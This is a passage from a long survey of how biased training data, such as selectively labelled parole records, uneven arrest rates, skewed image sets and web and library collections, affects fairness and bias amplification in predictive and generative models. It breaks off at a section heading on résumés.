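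Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study the medical version, in which developers count patients without a test result as healthy. Doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, so a model trained this way may recommend fewer tests for women. Chang and Wiens show that a developer can avoid this by training only on tested patients, as long as the recorded features capture everything relevant to the outcome. The parole example does not meet this condition because the board relies on unrecorded interviews. Even where the condition holds, the developer has no outcomes for people with a certain kind of record if the board never releases them.

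Leaving group membership out of the model also changes the result. In the parole example, the model would pool the 150 people released, of whom police rearrested 50, and forecast a 33% chance of rearrest for everyone. More generally, Rambachan and Roth show that when a model omits group membership, the gap in average forecasts can move in either direction, depending on whether the people affected by the official's prejudice have recorded characteristics more typical of their own group or the other group.

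To illustrate the theory, they used New York City's records of more than 4 million police stops and 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They kept only searches of African Americans and non-Hispanic white people, and treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the unrecorded information. They used one part of the data to build a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband. In the other part, they hid the results of the half of searches that scored below a cut-off, and simulated prejudice by setting a lower cut-off for African Americans.

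As the simulated prejudice grew, a model trained on the remaining results placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of its predictions. Models that predicted the search itself, or that used zeros for the hidden results, placed more in that half. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work with realistic records, but Rambachan and Roth added the prejudice themselves. The simulation does not show that any parole tool has reversed a board's bias.

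### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Now suppose the board releases everyone, and half the people in each group commit a new crime. Police catch 50% of the reoffenders in group A and 90% of those in group B. The recorded rearrest rates are then 25% and 45%, so even a perfectly fitted model rates group B as nearly twice as risky as group A. Testing the model on new arrest records would not expose the error, because the same police produce those records.

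Uneven detection makes the group that police watch more closely look worse in the data, while selective labels made the group that the board treated harshly look better. When both affect the same group, the two biases can offset each other and be hard to see. Suppose the 20% and 60% in the earlier example were rates of reoffending, and police caught 50% of reoffenders in group A and 90% in group B. The recorded rates among released prisoners would be 20% for group A and 18% for group B, so the groups would look almost the same despite a harsh board and uneven policing.

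Arrests misstate offending more for some types of crime than for others. The evidence of distortion is strongest for drug offences, which police often find by looking for them, so the records depend on where they patrol. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

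Violent crime shows a different pattern. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White.

| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
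| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For murder and rape, the gaps are small and average only 2 points within states. For robbery and assault, police were considerably more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders, so arrest records would understate the relative risk of Black offenders.

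Much of this gap comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in the Nashville area. Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders but only 5% of those by White offenders. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. A statewide tool trained on these arrests would therefore understate the risk of people from Memphis, whatever their race.

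Fogliato and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. The data cannot show which explanation is right, and they include only crimes known to police. Victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. Arrest can also be a poor measure of offending when the racial gap is small. Police made an arrest in only about a quarter of the recorded rapes, so rearrest greatly understates sexual reoffending in both groups.

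In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated how uneven arrest rates affect risk scores. They calculated four scores for 10,000 people with criminal records in Harris County, Texas. Three came from American pretrial tools and one from a British reconviction scale. Black people scored higher than White people of similar age, sex and arrest history, by 0.5 to 2.8% of each tool's range.

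They then repeated the comparison for people with similar offending, including crimes for which police made no arrest. To estimate total offences, they took arrest rates by race, sex and age from national surveys of drug use and of crime victims, and divided the number of arrests by these rates. For example, 10 arrests at a rate of 2% would imply 500 offences. They assigned the offences without an arrest to people at random, with more going to those already arrested for the same crime. The gap between Black and White scores rose to between 4.5% and 11% of the range.

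The larger gap persisted when they varied their assumptions, but its exact size is uncertain because they applied national arrest rates to one Texas county and nobody knows which individuals committed the hidden crimes. For Hispanic people, the estimates changed little and were less stable, partly because the victim survey had too few cases.

Wrong labels can also make extra information harmful. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If police there catch 60% of offences and police elsewhere catch 30%, three arrests suggest about 5 offences for the first person and 10 for the second. The first person is probably less likely to offend again, but may be more likely to be rearrested. A model trained on rearrests will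 use the neighbourhood to raise that person's risk score.

A mathematical proof shows that a developer should leave out a feature if, among people who are alike on the model's other inputs, it is linked to more rearrests but less offending, or the reverse. The proof covers models whose predictions are linear in that feature. In a simulation based on 25,918 felony cases, adding neighbourhood improved predictions of offending under some assumptions and worsened them under others. A test with health data gave a clearer answer because the data included both patients' costs and their illnesses. Of two models trained to predict costs, the one without past costs and demographic details found more of the patients with serious needs and selected more Black patients for extra care.

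### When a fairness constraint recovers the accurate rule

A fairness constraint is a condition that a model must satisfy during training. Such constraints usually make a model fit its training data less well, but Blum and Stangl prove that if the data are biased, a constraint can make the model more accurate for the real population.

In the example of the destroyed files, the accurate rule classes people with good records as low risk in both groups and makes 220 errors on the surviving files. An unconstrained model can reduce this to 210 errors by classing everyone in group B as high risk. Its false positive rate is then 33% in group A and 100% in group B.

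A constraint known as equal opportunity requires the two groups to have equal false positive rates. Under this constraint, the model could class all of group B as high risk only if it did the same to group A, which would bring the total to 300 errors. The accurate rule has a false positive rate of 33% in both groups, even in the surviving files, because the agency destroyed success files at the same rate for good and poor records. It is therefore the best rule the constraint allows, and the model learns it even if the developer doesn't know how many files are missing.

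Blum and Stangl's theorem covers files that disappear and successes that someone wrongly records as failures. Group A's data must be correct. The best rule must class the same share of each group as low risk and make errors at the same rate η in both, which implies that the groups have equal base rates. The constraint then recovers the accurate rule if two conditions hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × ((1 − η) × b × (1 − 2v) − η × k) > 0

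(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × ((1 − η) × k − η × b × (1 − 2v)) > 0

Here r is group B's share of the population, b and k are the shares of its success and failure files that survive, and v is the share of its surviving successes that appear as failures. The first condition ensures that the accurate rule fits better than classing everyone as high risk, and the second ensures that it fits better than classing everyone as low risk. In the example, r is 1/4, η and b are 1/3, k is 1 and v is 0, so the values for the two conditions are 0.22 and 0.39. If group B made up more than three quarters of the population, the first value would be negative and the constraint would fail. Sharma and Deshpande prove that under these assumptions the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extend the recovery result to cases where some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others'.

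Requiring the model to class equal shares of both groups as low risk would exclude the accurate rule, which puts 50% of group A but only 42% of group B's surviving files in that class. Equalised odds, which requires equal error rates both among people who were rearrested and among those who were not, can correct for missing files but not for wrong labels. Giving extra weight to group B's successes can correct for either problem alone but may fail when both are present.

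Uneven policing would call for a different fairness constraint. If police miss many reoffenders, false positive rates are unreliable because the people without a rearrest include hidden reoffenders. But if police miss reoffenders at random within each group, those they catch are a representative sample of that group's reoffenders. The constraint should then equalise, across groups, the share of rearrested people whom the model classes as high risk.

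Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that fairness constraints can correct distortions in rearrest data. Blum and Stangl's theorem supports this under its assumptions, but it is a strong assumption that the groups actually reoffend at equal rates. If they don't, the accurate rule may violate the constraint, and imposing the constraint could make the model less accurate.

### What a developer can detect from the records

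Missing people are the easiest defect to notice, but only if there is an outside count to compare with the data. In the example of the destroyed files, a prison's release register would show 180 people from group B, while the archive holds 120. Police rearrested 90 of those 120, or 75%. The rearrest rate for the whole group is therefore between 50%, if none of the missing 60 were rearrested, and 83%, if all of them were.

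With selective labels, a developer who has files on refused prisoners can count how many outcomes are missing. In the earlier parole example, the data show only that group B's rate is between 10% and 60%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how the board chose whom to release. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that a developer can work out the trade-off between fairness and accuracy if people with the same recorded attributes are equally risky whether or not officials selected them. The records cannot confirm that assumption, because they lack outcomes for the people who were not selected.

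Even without that assumption, Liu and colleagues can sometimes construct an alternative to an existing tool that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. Here, accuracy means the share of correct decisions, and fairness means equal decision rates for the two groups.

A biased label is recorded like any other, so the data don't show how many labels are wrong. If 25% of one group and 45% of another are rearrested, the groups may reoffend equally often but be policed unequally, or they may reoffend at those different rates and police catch everyone who does. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova ask how many undetected reoffenders would overturn a finding. They fitted a risk score to Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of White offenders. If police had missed just 6.9% of White reoffenders and no Black reoffenders,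 the score could have been calibrated.

This analysis assumes that police never arrest an innocent person. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which repeats part of the analysis, warns that unrealistic assumptions can make such calculations dangerously reassuring. Better evidence has to come from outside arrest records. Surveys of victims and offenders can help, but they rarely follow the same people for the two or three years that a parole score covers. Researchers can't use national police data to track people over that period either, because the data contain no identifiers linking an offender's separate incidents.

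## Controlled experiments that vary the skew in the training data

In a controlled experiment, unlike in a study of parole records, researchers set the skew in the training data and know the right answer for every example, so they can measure how much bias training adds. Most of these experiments use images. They usually compare a model's bias with the skew in its training data, so they offer little evidence about society or the officials a model might replace.

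### The cooking photographs

A finding from photographs with a naturally occurring skew prompted much of this work. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) used imSitu, a collection of web photographs labelled with an activity and the people and things involved. They kept about 60,000 pictures, covering 212 activities that people do. Women were the cooks in 67% of the training pictures labelled "cooking". When the trained model labelled new pictures, it identified the cook as a woman in 84% of those it classed as cooking.

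Amplification was strong for cooking. Across all activities, it averaged 5.0 percentage points, and only 46% of activities showed any. For activities in which one gender made up at least 70% of the people in the training data, the average was 7.2 points. In COCO, another collection of photographs, the average across 66 kinds of object was 3.6 points.

The model chose the activity and the person's gender together, so when a picture left the gender unclear, it could rely on the link between women and cooking. To limit this, Zhao and colleagues required men's share of the predictions for each activity to stay within 5 points of their share in the training data. An algorithm labelled all the test pictures, penalised pairings that occurred too often and labelled the pictures again, for up to 100 rounds. Average amplification on the test pictures fell from 4.2 points to 2.5 in imSitu and from 4.0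 to 2.1 in COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, women's share fell only from 84% to 80%.

The constraint did not change the trained model, so the part of the excess it removed must have depended on how the model turned its scores into labels. It worked less well for activities with little initial skew, which Zhao and colleagues thought was probably because of gender clues in the pictures. Their study cannot isolate the effect of skew, since heavily skewed activities may also be harder to recognise. Their measure also had the faults that later led to the directional measure.

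### Setting the skew by hand

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Melissa Hall and colleagues created both the groups and the skew. They used small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and of animals, vehicles and other objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They labeled a random half of the object types "positive" and the rest "negative", and trained a network to tell the two apart. To create groups, they inverted the colors of some of the images.

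Hall and colleagues set the skew with a parameter ε between 0 and 0.5. They inverted positive images at a rate of 1/2 − ε and negative images at a rate of 1/2 + ε. With ε = 0.3, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. An inverted image then had a 20% chance of being positive, and an uninverted image had an 80% chance. If inversion represents group membership and a positive label represents rearrest, the data correspond to parole records in which one group has a rearrest rate of 20% and the other 80%.

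On new images with the same skew, the networks amplified the gap at every intermediate value of ε. Amplification generally grew with the skew until the skew was close to its maximum. Measured amplification was zero at ε = 0, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because the directional measure can miss gaps when the data are balanced. At ε = 0.5, the clothing network showed no amplification because a gap of 100 points cannot grow, and the CIFAR-100 network narrowed the gap, probably because it could not always tell whether an image was inverted.

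*Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) reports a related pattern using a different measure, the variation in amplification across subgroups. Under standard training, this variation rose from 0.233 to 1.000 and then 2.748 as the training skew increased over three levels. With two correction methods, it never exceeded 0.258.

To test the effect of model size, Hall and colleagues varied the depth of the CIFAR-100 networks from 8 to 110 layers, as well as their width and the strength of regularisation. Amplification was lowest at medium capacity and higher above and below that. They suggest that a small network relies on inversion because it is easy to detect, while a large one can learn to recognise the objects and still use inversion to make its predictions more confident. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width, so the most accurate networks were not the ones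 that amplified least.

More training images also always improved accuracy, but amplification peaked at an intermediate number. Hall and colleagues suspect that with very few images, the network learned chance patterns in the sample rather than the skew, and so could not amplify the skew.

Amplification depended heavily on training time. At ε = 0.3, it was strongest early on, fell as accuracy improved and rose slightly near the end. The network quickly became accurate on images with the usual label for their group, but took much longer to learn the exceptions. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) found something similar in their mathematical analysis, *When majority rules, minority loses*. Under their assumptions, a model tends at first to learn only the majority's traits, and they derive a minimum amount of further training needed to get beyond this stage.

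Hall and colleagues then tested whether the early amplification arose because inversion is easier to recognize than the object. They swapped the roles, so that the network had to predict inversion and the type of object became the group. Early in training, the network now narrowed the gap instead of widening it. In another test, they blended a picture showing the group with one showing the class to predict, and varied how visible each was. The networks narrowed the gap when the group picture was faint and widened it increasingly as that picture came to dominate.

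Parole data resemble the condition with the most amplification, because home area and other entries can make group membership fairly easy to infer, whereas rearrest is hard to predict. Longer training helped with images because the object was visible in them. It would probably help less with parolees, because their files do not contain enough information to predict rearrest reliably.

### What an artificial group can tell us about people

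Artificial groups are useful because their only connection with the outcome is the one the researcher creates. For example, trousers are no more likely than shirts to appear as photographic negatives until a researcher inverts more of the trouser images. If the model's predictions are more skewed than its training data, the extra skew must therefore come from the model and its training. The researcher can also change one condition at a time.

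Groups of people differ in many ways at once, including age, address, schooling and contact with police, so a parole model can infer group membership from dozens of weak clues. Inversion changes the whole image and is very easy to detect. A separate network recognised it in 100% of the clothing images and 96% of the CIFAR-100 images. The size of the effect in these tests is therefore a poor guide to its size in a parole tool.

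Unlike many rearrest records, the labels in image experiments are correct, so every excess prediction is a mistake. Hall and colleagues also caution that they studied only image tasks with two groups and two possible answers.

### Adding answers from English learners

A study of automated exam scoring by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of the effect's size outside artificial tests, for a real group: students who are still learning English. The study used answers to five questions from California's eighth-grade science test, with each answer scored 0, 1 or 2 by human raters. Each question had about 200,000 answers, some 30,000 of them from English learners. To imitate a shortage of data, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on only 1% of the training answers, about 1,400 per question. They repeated the training ten times from different random starting points.

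The comparison group was students who were not English learners. On all five questions, the model widened the gap between the two groups' shares of top scores by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap in the human scores. The increase was far smaller than the 17 points for cooking, but it was statistically significant on every question. This result does not show whether the human raters marked English learners too harshly.

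Wang and colleagues then added 20 high-scoring answers by English learners to the training data for each question, and tried four ways of obtaining those answers. The table shows by how many percentage points the model widened the gap.

| Added answers | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 1.32 | 0.73 | 1.56 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
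| Copies of existing answers | 1.07 | 1.21 | 0.36 | 2.00 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| Paraphrases of existing answers | 0.82 | 1.32 | 0.75 | 2.23 | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| Real new answers | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 1.70 | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic answers | −0.14 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Another language model, GPT-4o, produced each synthetic answer by rewriting the scientific content of a high-scoring answer from a student outside the group in an English learner's style. A filter then discarded results that looked artificial.

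Copying a rare group's answers gives the group more weight in training without adding new wording, and on average it changed almost nothing. Adding new answers helped more, which suggests that the original answers were too similar as well as too few. However, real new answers made little difference on question 5, and no method helped on question 4, so scarcity cannot be the whole explanation. The differences are also often no larger than the variation between the ten training runs.

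Synthetic examples helped more in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026). A model trained first on synthetic images balanced across demographic groups and then on 585 real images scored 0.52 for its worst-served subgroup, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A model trained on all 58,499 real images scored 0.17.

### Why equal counts can leave amplification in place

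Making the counts equal often fails to remove amplification, because other features still differ between the groups. For example, a developer could select 100 parolees whom police rearrested and 100 whom they did not from each group, then train a model only on whether each person has had parole revoked before.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation, rearrested | 40 | 70 |
| Revocation, not rearrested | 10 | 40 |
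| No revocation, rearrested | 60 | 30 |
| No revocation, not rearrested | 90 | 60 |
| Recorded rearrest rate | 50% | 50% |
| Classed as high risk | 25% | 55% |

Police rearrested 69% of the people with a revocation and 38% of those without one, so a threshold of 50% labels everyone with a revocation high-risk. Rearrest rates are the same in both groups, but the shares labeled high-risk differ by 30 points. Equalizing the counts removed the link between group and rearrest but not the link between group and revocations. Adding group membership to the model would not change anyone's label here.

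Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *Making Bias Amplification in Balanced Datasets Directional and Interpretable*, found such a gap in records from COMPAS, the Florida risk tool. They selected 874 people for each combination of race (Black or white) and outcome (rearrested within two years or not). They then trained a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, on age and four counts of earlier offences. It predicted rearrest for 46% of the Black people (800 of 1,748) and 34% of the white people (603 of 1,748). The directional measure was nevertheless zero. The tree made these predictions about the same people it was trained on, so the gap could differ for new people.

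Images contain many more clues of this kind, most of them unlabeled. Tokas and colleagues give the example of hairnets. If women in cooking pictures usually wear them and men usually do not, a model can connect hairnets, cooking and women even when the pictures show equal numbers of men and women cooking.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested equal counts on imSitu and COCO. They trained one model to guess a person's gender from the correct labels for a picture and another to guess it from a recognition model's outputs. They measured amplification as how much more often gender could be guessed from the outputs than from labels with the same number of random errors. Equal counts made the labels much less revealing. In COCO, guesses based on them fell from 68% correct to 53%, close to chance. Yet amplification barely changed, going from 9.9 to 10.4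 points in COCO and from 20.5 to 21.6 in imSitu.

The result is less clear-cut for two reasons. Equalizing the counts required discarding 73% of the COCO training pictures and 40% of the imSitu ones, which made the recognition models less accurate. Also, the guesses based on the model used its graded scores, which can contain more information than the yes-or-no labels used for the data.

Hiding parts of the pictures gives better evidence about what causes amplification. When Wang and colleagues blacked out a box around each person, amplification fell by about half, to 5.3 points in COCO and 10.1 in imSitu. The model could no longer see the people, so their surroundings must have contained gender clues.

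They also tried adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict gender from the recognition model's internal features and the recognition model is trained to make those predictions fail. This reduced amplification to 4.6 points in COCO and 6.6 in imSitu, but slightly lowered accuracy. The output constraint from the cooking study did not improve this measure, which was 12.9 points before and 13.2 after. The constraint corrects the totals for each object but leaves gender clues in the individual outputs.

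In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried balancing the clues as well. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, which match images with captions, each on a billion image-text pairs. Balancing gender against occupations weakened the models' associations between the two. Also balancing gender against clues such as computers and briefcases made those associations stronger again, probably because the data could not satisfy all the conditions at once.

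### When rebalancing works

Reweighting has the same aim as equal counts but discards nobody. Each person counts in training according to this weight:

weight = P(Y) × P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

Y is the outcome, Z is the group, and P(Y, Z) is the share of people with that combination. Of the 200 parolees in the earlier example, 35% were rearrested, half belonged to group B, and 20% were rearrested members of group B. A rearrested person in group B therefore gets a weight of 0.35 × 0.5 / 0.20 = 0.875, and a rearrested person in group A gets 1.17. After weighting, both groups have a rearrest rate of 35%.

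Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) tested when this kind of balancing works in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. Their models classified handwritten digits as smaller or larger than 5. A strip of red or blue noise at the top of each image marked its group, and in the skewed data the colour nearly always matched the answer. The researchers tested the models on images in which group and answer were unrelated.

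| Training data | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 72% | 38% |
| Balanced | 88% | 84% |
| Balanced, with a second cue linked to the answer | 65% | 56% |
| Balanced, with a strip colour that depends on group and answer | 67% | 0% |

Balancing worked well when the strip was the only misleading cue. It failed when Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross whose position was also linked to the answer, because they had balanced only the strip.

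In the last row, one colour appeared if the image belonged to the second group, if the answer was "larger", or both. With balanced data, "larger" is correct for two of the three combinations that produce this colour. A model that relies on the colour is wrong every time on the third, where the image belongs to the second group but the answer is not "larger". Disciplinary findings in a prison file could have the same effect if they depend both on a person's conduct and on how closely staff watch the person's group.

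In a test that used Amazon reviews, balancing reduced the difference in error rates between two artificial groups from 0.54 to 0.06, but it also lowered accuracy on the training distribution from 66% to 57%.

Later experiments also give mixed results. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) again used coloured digits and found that balancing the data helped more when the original skew was stronger. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) describes a face classifier that labelled some of its own training images, with equal numbers of men and women. This closed 44% of the gap between the genders.

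Training on equal numbers from each group can even widen a gap. *VoxAnon* (2026) covers software that disguises a speaker's voice, and found that balanced training made high-pitched speakers, who were already easier to re-identify, even more so relative to others. Balanced data may not be enough, in part because the task itself can be harder for one group. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) cites a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease that performed markedly better for women than for men, although its training scans were balanced by sex.

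Having fewer examples of one group does not always widen the gap between groups. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers trained several models on data from which they had removed increasing shares of the minority group. With US income data, the gap between men and women changed little until the most extreme setting, where it rose from about 0.1 to between 0.21 and 0.30. With COMPAS data, the racial gap did not grow in any of the three models tested, and with logistic regression it went from 0.17 to 0.16.

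### Settings that change the bias without retraining

The experiments so far mostly changed the data or the training. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, kept the trained model fixed and changed only how it produced its outputs. They studied diffusion models, which create an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. One setting, the guidance scale w, controls how strongly each step follows the request:

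guided direction = s(y) + w × (s(y) − s(∅))

Here s(y) is the direction of change the network computes for the requested class y, and s(∅) is the direction it computes when no class is requested. A higher w exaggerates whatever distinguishes the class from other images, including accidental features such as a background colour.

Suppose the training data contains two digits, each shown on its own usual background colour in 90% of its pictures. If guidance worked exactly as intended, w = 1 would raise the share with the usual colour to 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or 99%. Real models follow this calculation only roughly, but the share rose with w in Roos and colleagues' tests with coloured digits. It was lower than in the training data when w was low and there were few steps, and higher when w was high, so the same trained model could reduce or amplify the bias in its data.

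The number of steps had a similar effect in a test with ten digits and ten colours, where few steps reduced the bias and many steps amplified it. Roos and colleagues suspect that numerical errors in a short run push some images away from the most common pattern. They also tested faces in which age was linked to gender, but they report the skew of that dataset as 95% in one place and 99.5% in another, so the digit test is stronger evidence of amplification.

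They then asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for "a portrait photo of a lawyer", using between 6 and 250 steps. A second model judged the gender of the person in each picture. Depending on the number of steps, the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell from about 1 in 20 to about 1 in 77. Picture quality soon stopped improving with more steps, but the share of men kept rising.

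Roos and colleagues did not estimate how many lawyers in the training pictures were men, so this test cannot show whether any setting amplified the bias in the data. An earlier study they cite found that much of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification arose because researchers tested it with short, gender-neutral prompts, while the captions in its training data were more detailed.

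## Web and library collections compared with the population, and with the models trained on them

To find out whether an image generator shows too many male lawyers, a researcher needs to count male and female lawyers in the workforce, the training pictures and the generated pictures. A few studies have made such counts for web pages, books and the models trained on them. Most of these studies cover occupations, for which labour surveys provide a population benchmark, so they offer only indirect evidence about how a chatbot would treat a parole applicant.

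### Who writes web pages, and which pages developers keep

Developers of language models often take web text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used "about me" and "about us" pages to find out who had created part of this archive. They found 10.3 million websites with such a page in archives from 2020 to 2023.

Organisations ran about three quarters of these sites. Most of the sites that could be linked to a country were American or British. Of the 2.6 million sites run by individuals, 1.1 million (42%) had a creator with a role in the arts, design, entertainment, sport or media, such as photographer or writer. That is far above the share of such jobs in any country's workforce. The study gives no shares by race or gender because few creators state either. It also leaves out every site without an "about" page.

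Research on particular websites fills part of this gap. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, cite studies from 2011 and 2013 which found that Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's users were disproportionately male. Women are also scarce as subjects. They account for fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies, according to research that Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) cite in *How Far Can Bias Go?*

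Before training, developers discard pages they consider low quality. Some filters score a page by its resemblance to a reference collection such as Wikipedia, so they can favour that collection's subjects. Others apply fixed rules about length, repetition and symbols. Lucy and colleagues took a random page from each site and applied one such set of rules, which Google DeepMind's researchers had written for the language model Gopher.

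| Sites grouped by | Lowest share removed | Highest share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| Creator's role | Counsellor, 16% | Jewellery designer, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |

If a crawl contained equal numbers of law and fashion pages, the filtered collection would have about three law pages for every two fashion pages. Lucy and colleagues inspected pages from heavily filtered topics and found many product lists that had probably relied on pictures, so this difference does not show that the rules discard writing by women. The regional differences are much smaller. If the crawl contained equal numbers of Northern European and East Asian pages, the filtered collection would have only 7% more Northern European pages than East Asian ones.

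Some language filters also discard English pages from countries where English is not the main language, because they treat each page as being in only one language. According to *Position*, documented training collections are often at least 90% English.

For questions about parole, prisoners are probably the most important missing authors. Few of them can publish a website, whereas filters keep pages about law at a higher rate than almost any others. Much of what a model learns about prisoners therefore probably comes from lawyers, journalists and officials, though none of these studies measured that directly.

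### Old books and unusual court cases

Library collections have a different skew, because most of their text is old. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) describe the 1,075,899 volumes in Harvard Library's part of the Google Books scanning project. They released the text of 983,004 of them, about 242 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a cleaned version of the same volumes, divided into sentences and sections.

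Catalogue records gave a usable date for 68% of the volumes. Of those, 89% were published from 1820 to 1920, so most appeared before American women had a constitutional right to vote. English accounts for 44% of the text, German for 17% and French for 14%. The collection includes text in 379 languages, but no other language exceeds about 4%.

Law is the second-largest subject, with 13% of the volumes, after language and literature with 24%. These shares are approximate because a classifier assigned the subjects from details such as title and author, and librarians did not check individual volumes. A model trained on this collection would probably learn a lot about courts and punishment from books more than a century old. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that the books include racist, sexist and colonial attitudes, and that the collection was not assembled to give a balanced view of any topic.

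Copyright explains little of the collection's skew toward old books. Only 1.6% of the scanned volumes were known to be under copyright, and another 7% had unknown copyright status. Removing both groups changed the collection little because the scanned volumes were already mostly old. Developers who want recent books have to find them elsewhere, and those books are often under copyright.

The effect of past acquisition is harder to measure, because a catalogue lists only the books that librarians acquired and no complete list exists of what people wrote. Cargnelutti and colleagues acknowledge that "the act of collecting materials is not always neutral", but they cannot estimate how many books by a particular group are missing. Repetition can add further skew, since about 3.8% of the volumes in the released collection are probably near-duplicates of others, and their contents count more than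 once unless a developer removes the duplicates.

It is uncertain what a model trained only on these books would learn. Cargnelutti and colleagues planned to work with AI laboratories to test how the collection affects models, but they reported no results. Guilbeault and colleagues cite some indirect evidence, from research that found gender stereotypes in text declined over the last century. A model trained only on older text would therefore probably learn stronger stereotypes than one trained on recent text.

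Published court opinions are also a kind of library, and they describe unusual cases. Most American criminal convictions follow a guilty plea, and judges rarely write detailed opinions in those cases. Parole decisions appear in law reports even less often. For example, a parole board might hear 1,000 applications and grant 600. Nobody would sue over a grant, but 20 of the 400 refused prisoners might, and courts might publish opinions in 10 of those cases. All 10 opinions would describe refusals, although the board released 60% of applicants.

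Charles Kemp's lawsuit against the Nevada parole board entered the public record through a court opinion. A model that learned about parole only from such opinions would be trained on many disputed refusals and almost no routine releases, however many opinions its developer collected.

### Women's ages in pictures, text and résumés

Age is a convenient test of how far online material departs from society because researchers can check it against official records. According to US census data, women and men in the workforce have been similar in age since at least 2009. But Guilbeault and colleagues found that women consistently appear younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos.

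The researchers searched Google Images for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour". Three people judged the gender of each face and placed its age in one of seven bands. On average, women were judged to be 0.37 of a band younger than men. In Wikipedia's images, the gap was 0.71 of a band.

Make-up and photo filters could have misled the people estimating ages from pictures, so Guilbeault and colleagues also examined celebrities whose real ages were public. The women were 6.5 years younger than the men on the film database IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. Since these ages are correct, the gap comes from who is pictured. Videos showed a similar pattern. In one collection of YouTube clips, 33% of the women were classified as young, compared with 20% of the men.

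The comparison with the census is coarser because the census data did not give ages for women and men within each occupation. Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 of their categories to census occupations, but had to compare whole industries. In sales, management and natural resources, the age gap was larger in Google Images than in any census year. In sales, production and service, women were older than men in every census year, but Google Images showed the men as older. The gap also tended to skew towards older men in occupations with higher status and pay, although these correlations were only about 0.1.

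The same association appears in language models. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older people (correlation 0.87). Eight other models gave similar results. Guilbeault and colleagues used the models to measure what online text contains, so this test cannot distinguish a skew in the text from one that the models added.

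#### The search experiment

To test whether such images affect people, Guilbeault and colleagues ran an experiment that 459 US participants completed. One group searched Google Images for occupations, uploaded a picture of each and estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before making the same estimates.

In the control group, people who associated an occupation with women estimated its workers to be 2.15 years younger than those who associated it with men. Among people who had searched for pictures of the occupation, the gap between those who uploaded a woman and those who uploaded a man was 0.84 years larger, after adjusting for differences between occupations and between participants. A simpler comparison within the search group gave a gap of 5.46 years, but that may partly reflect who chose which picture.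 The researchers randomly assigned people to see occupational images, but the participants chose whether to upload a woman or a man.

The control group also gave higher ideal hiring ages for occupations they associated with men. This shows a link between beliefs about gender and age, but the study did not follow real hiring decisions.

#### The résumé test

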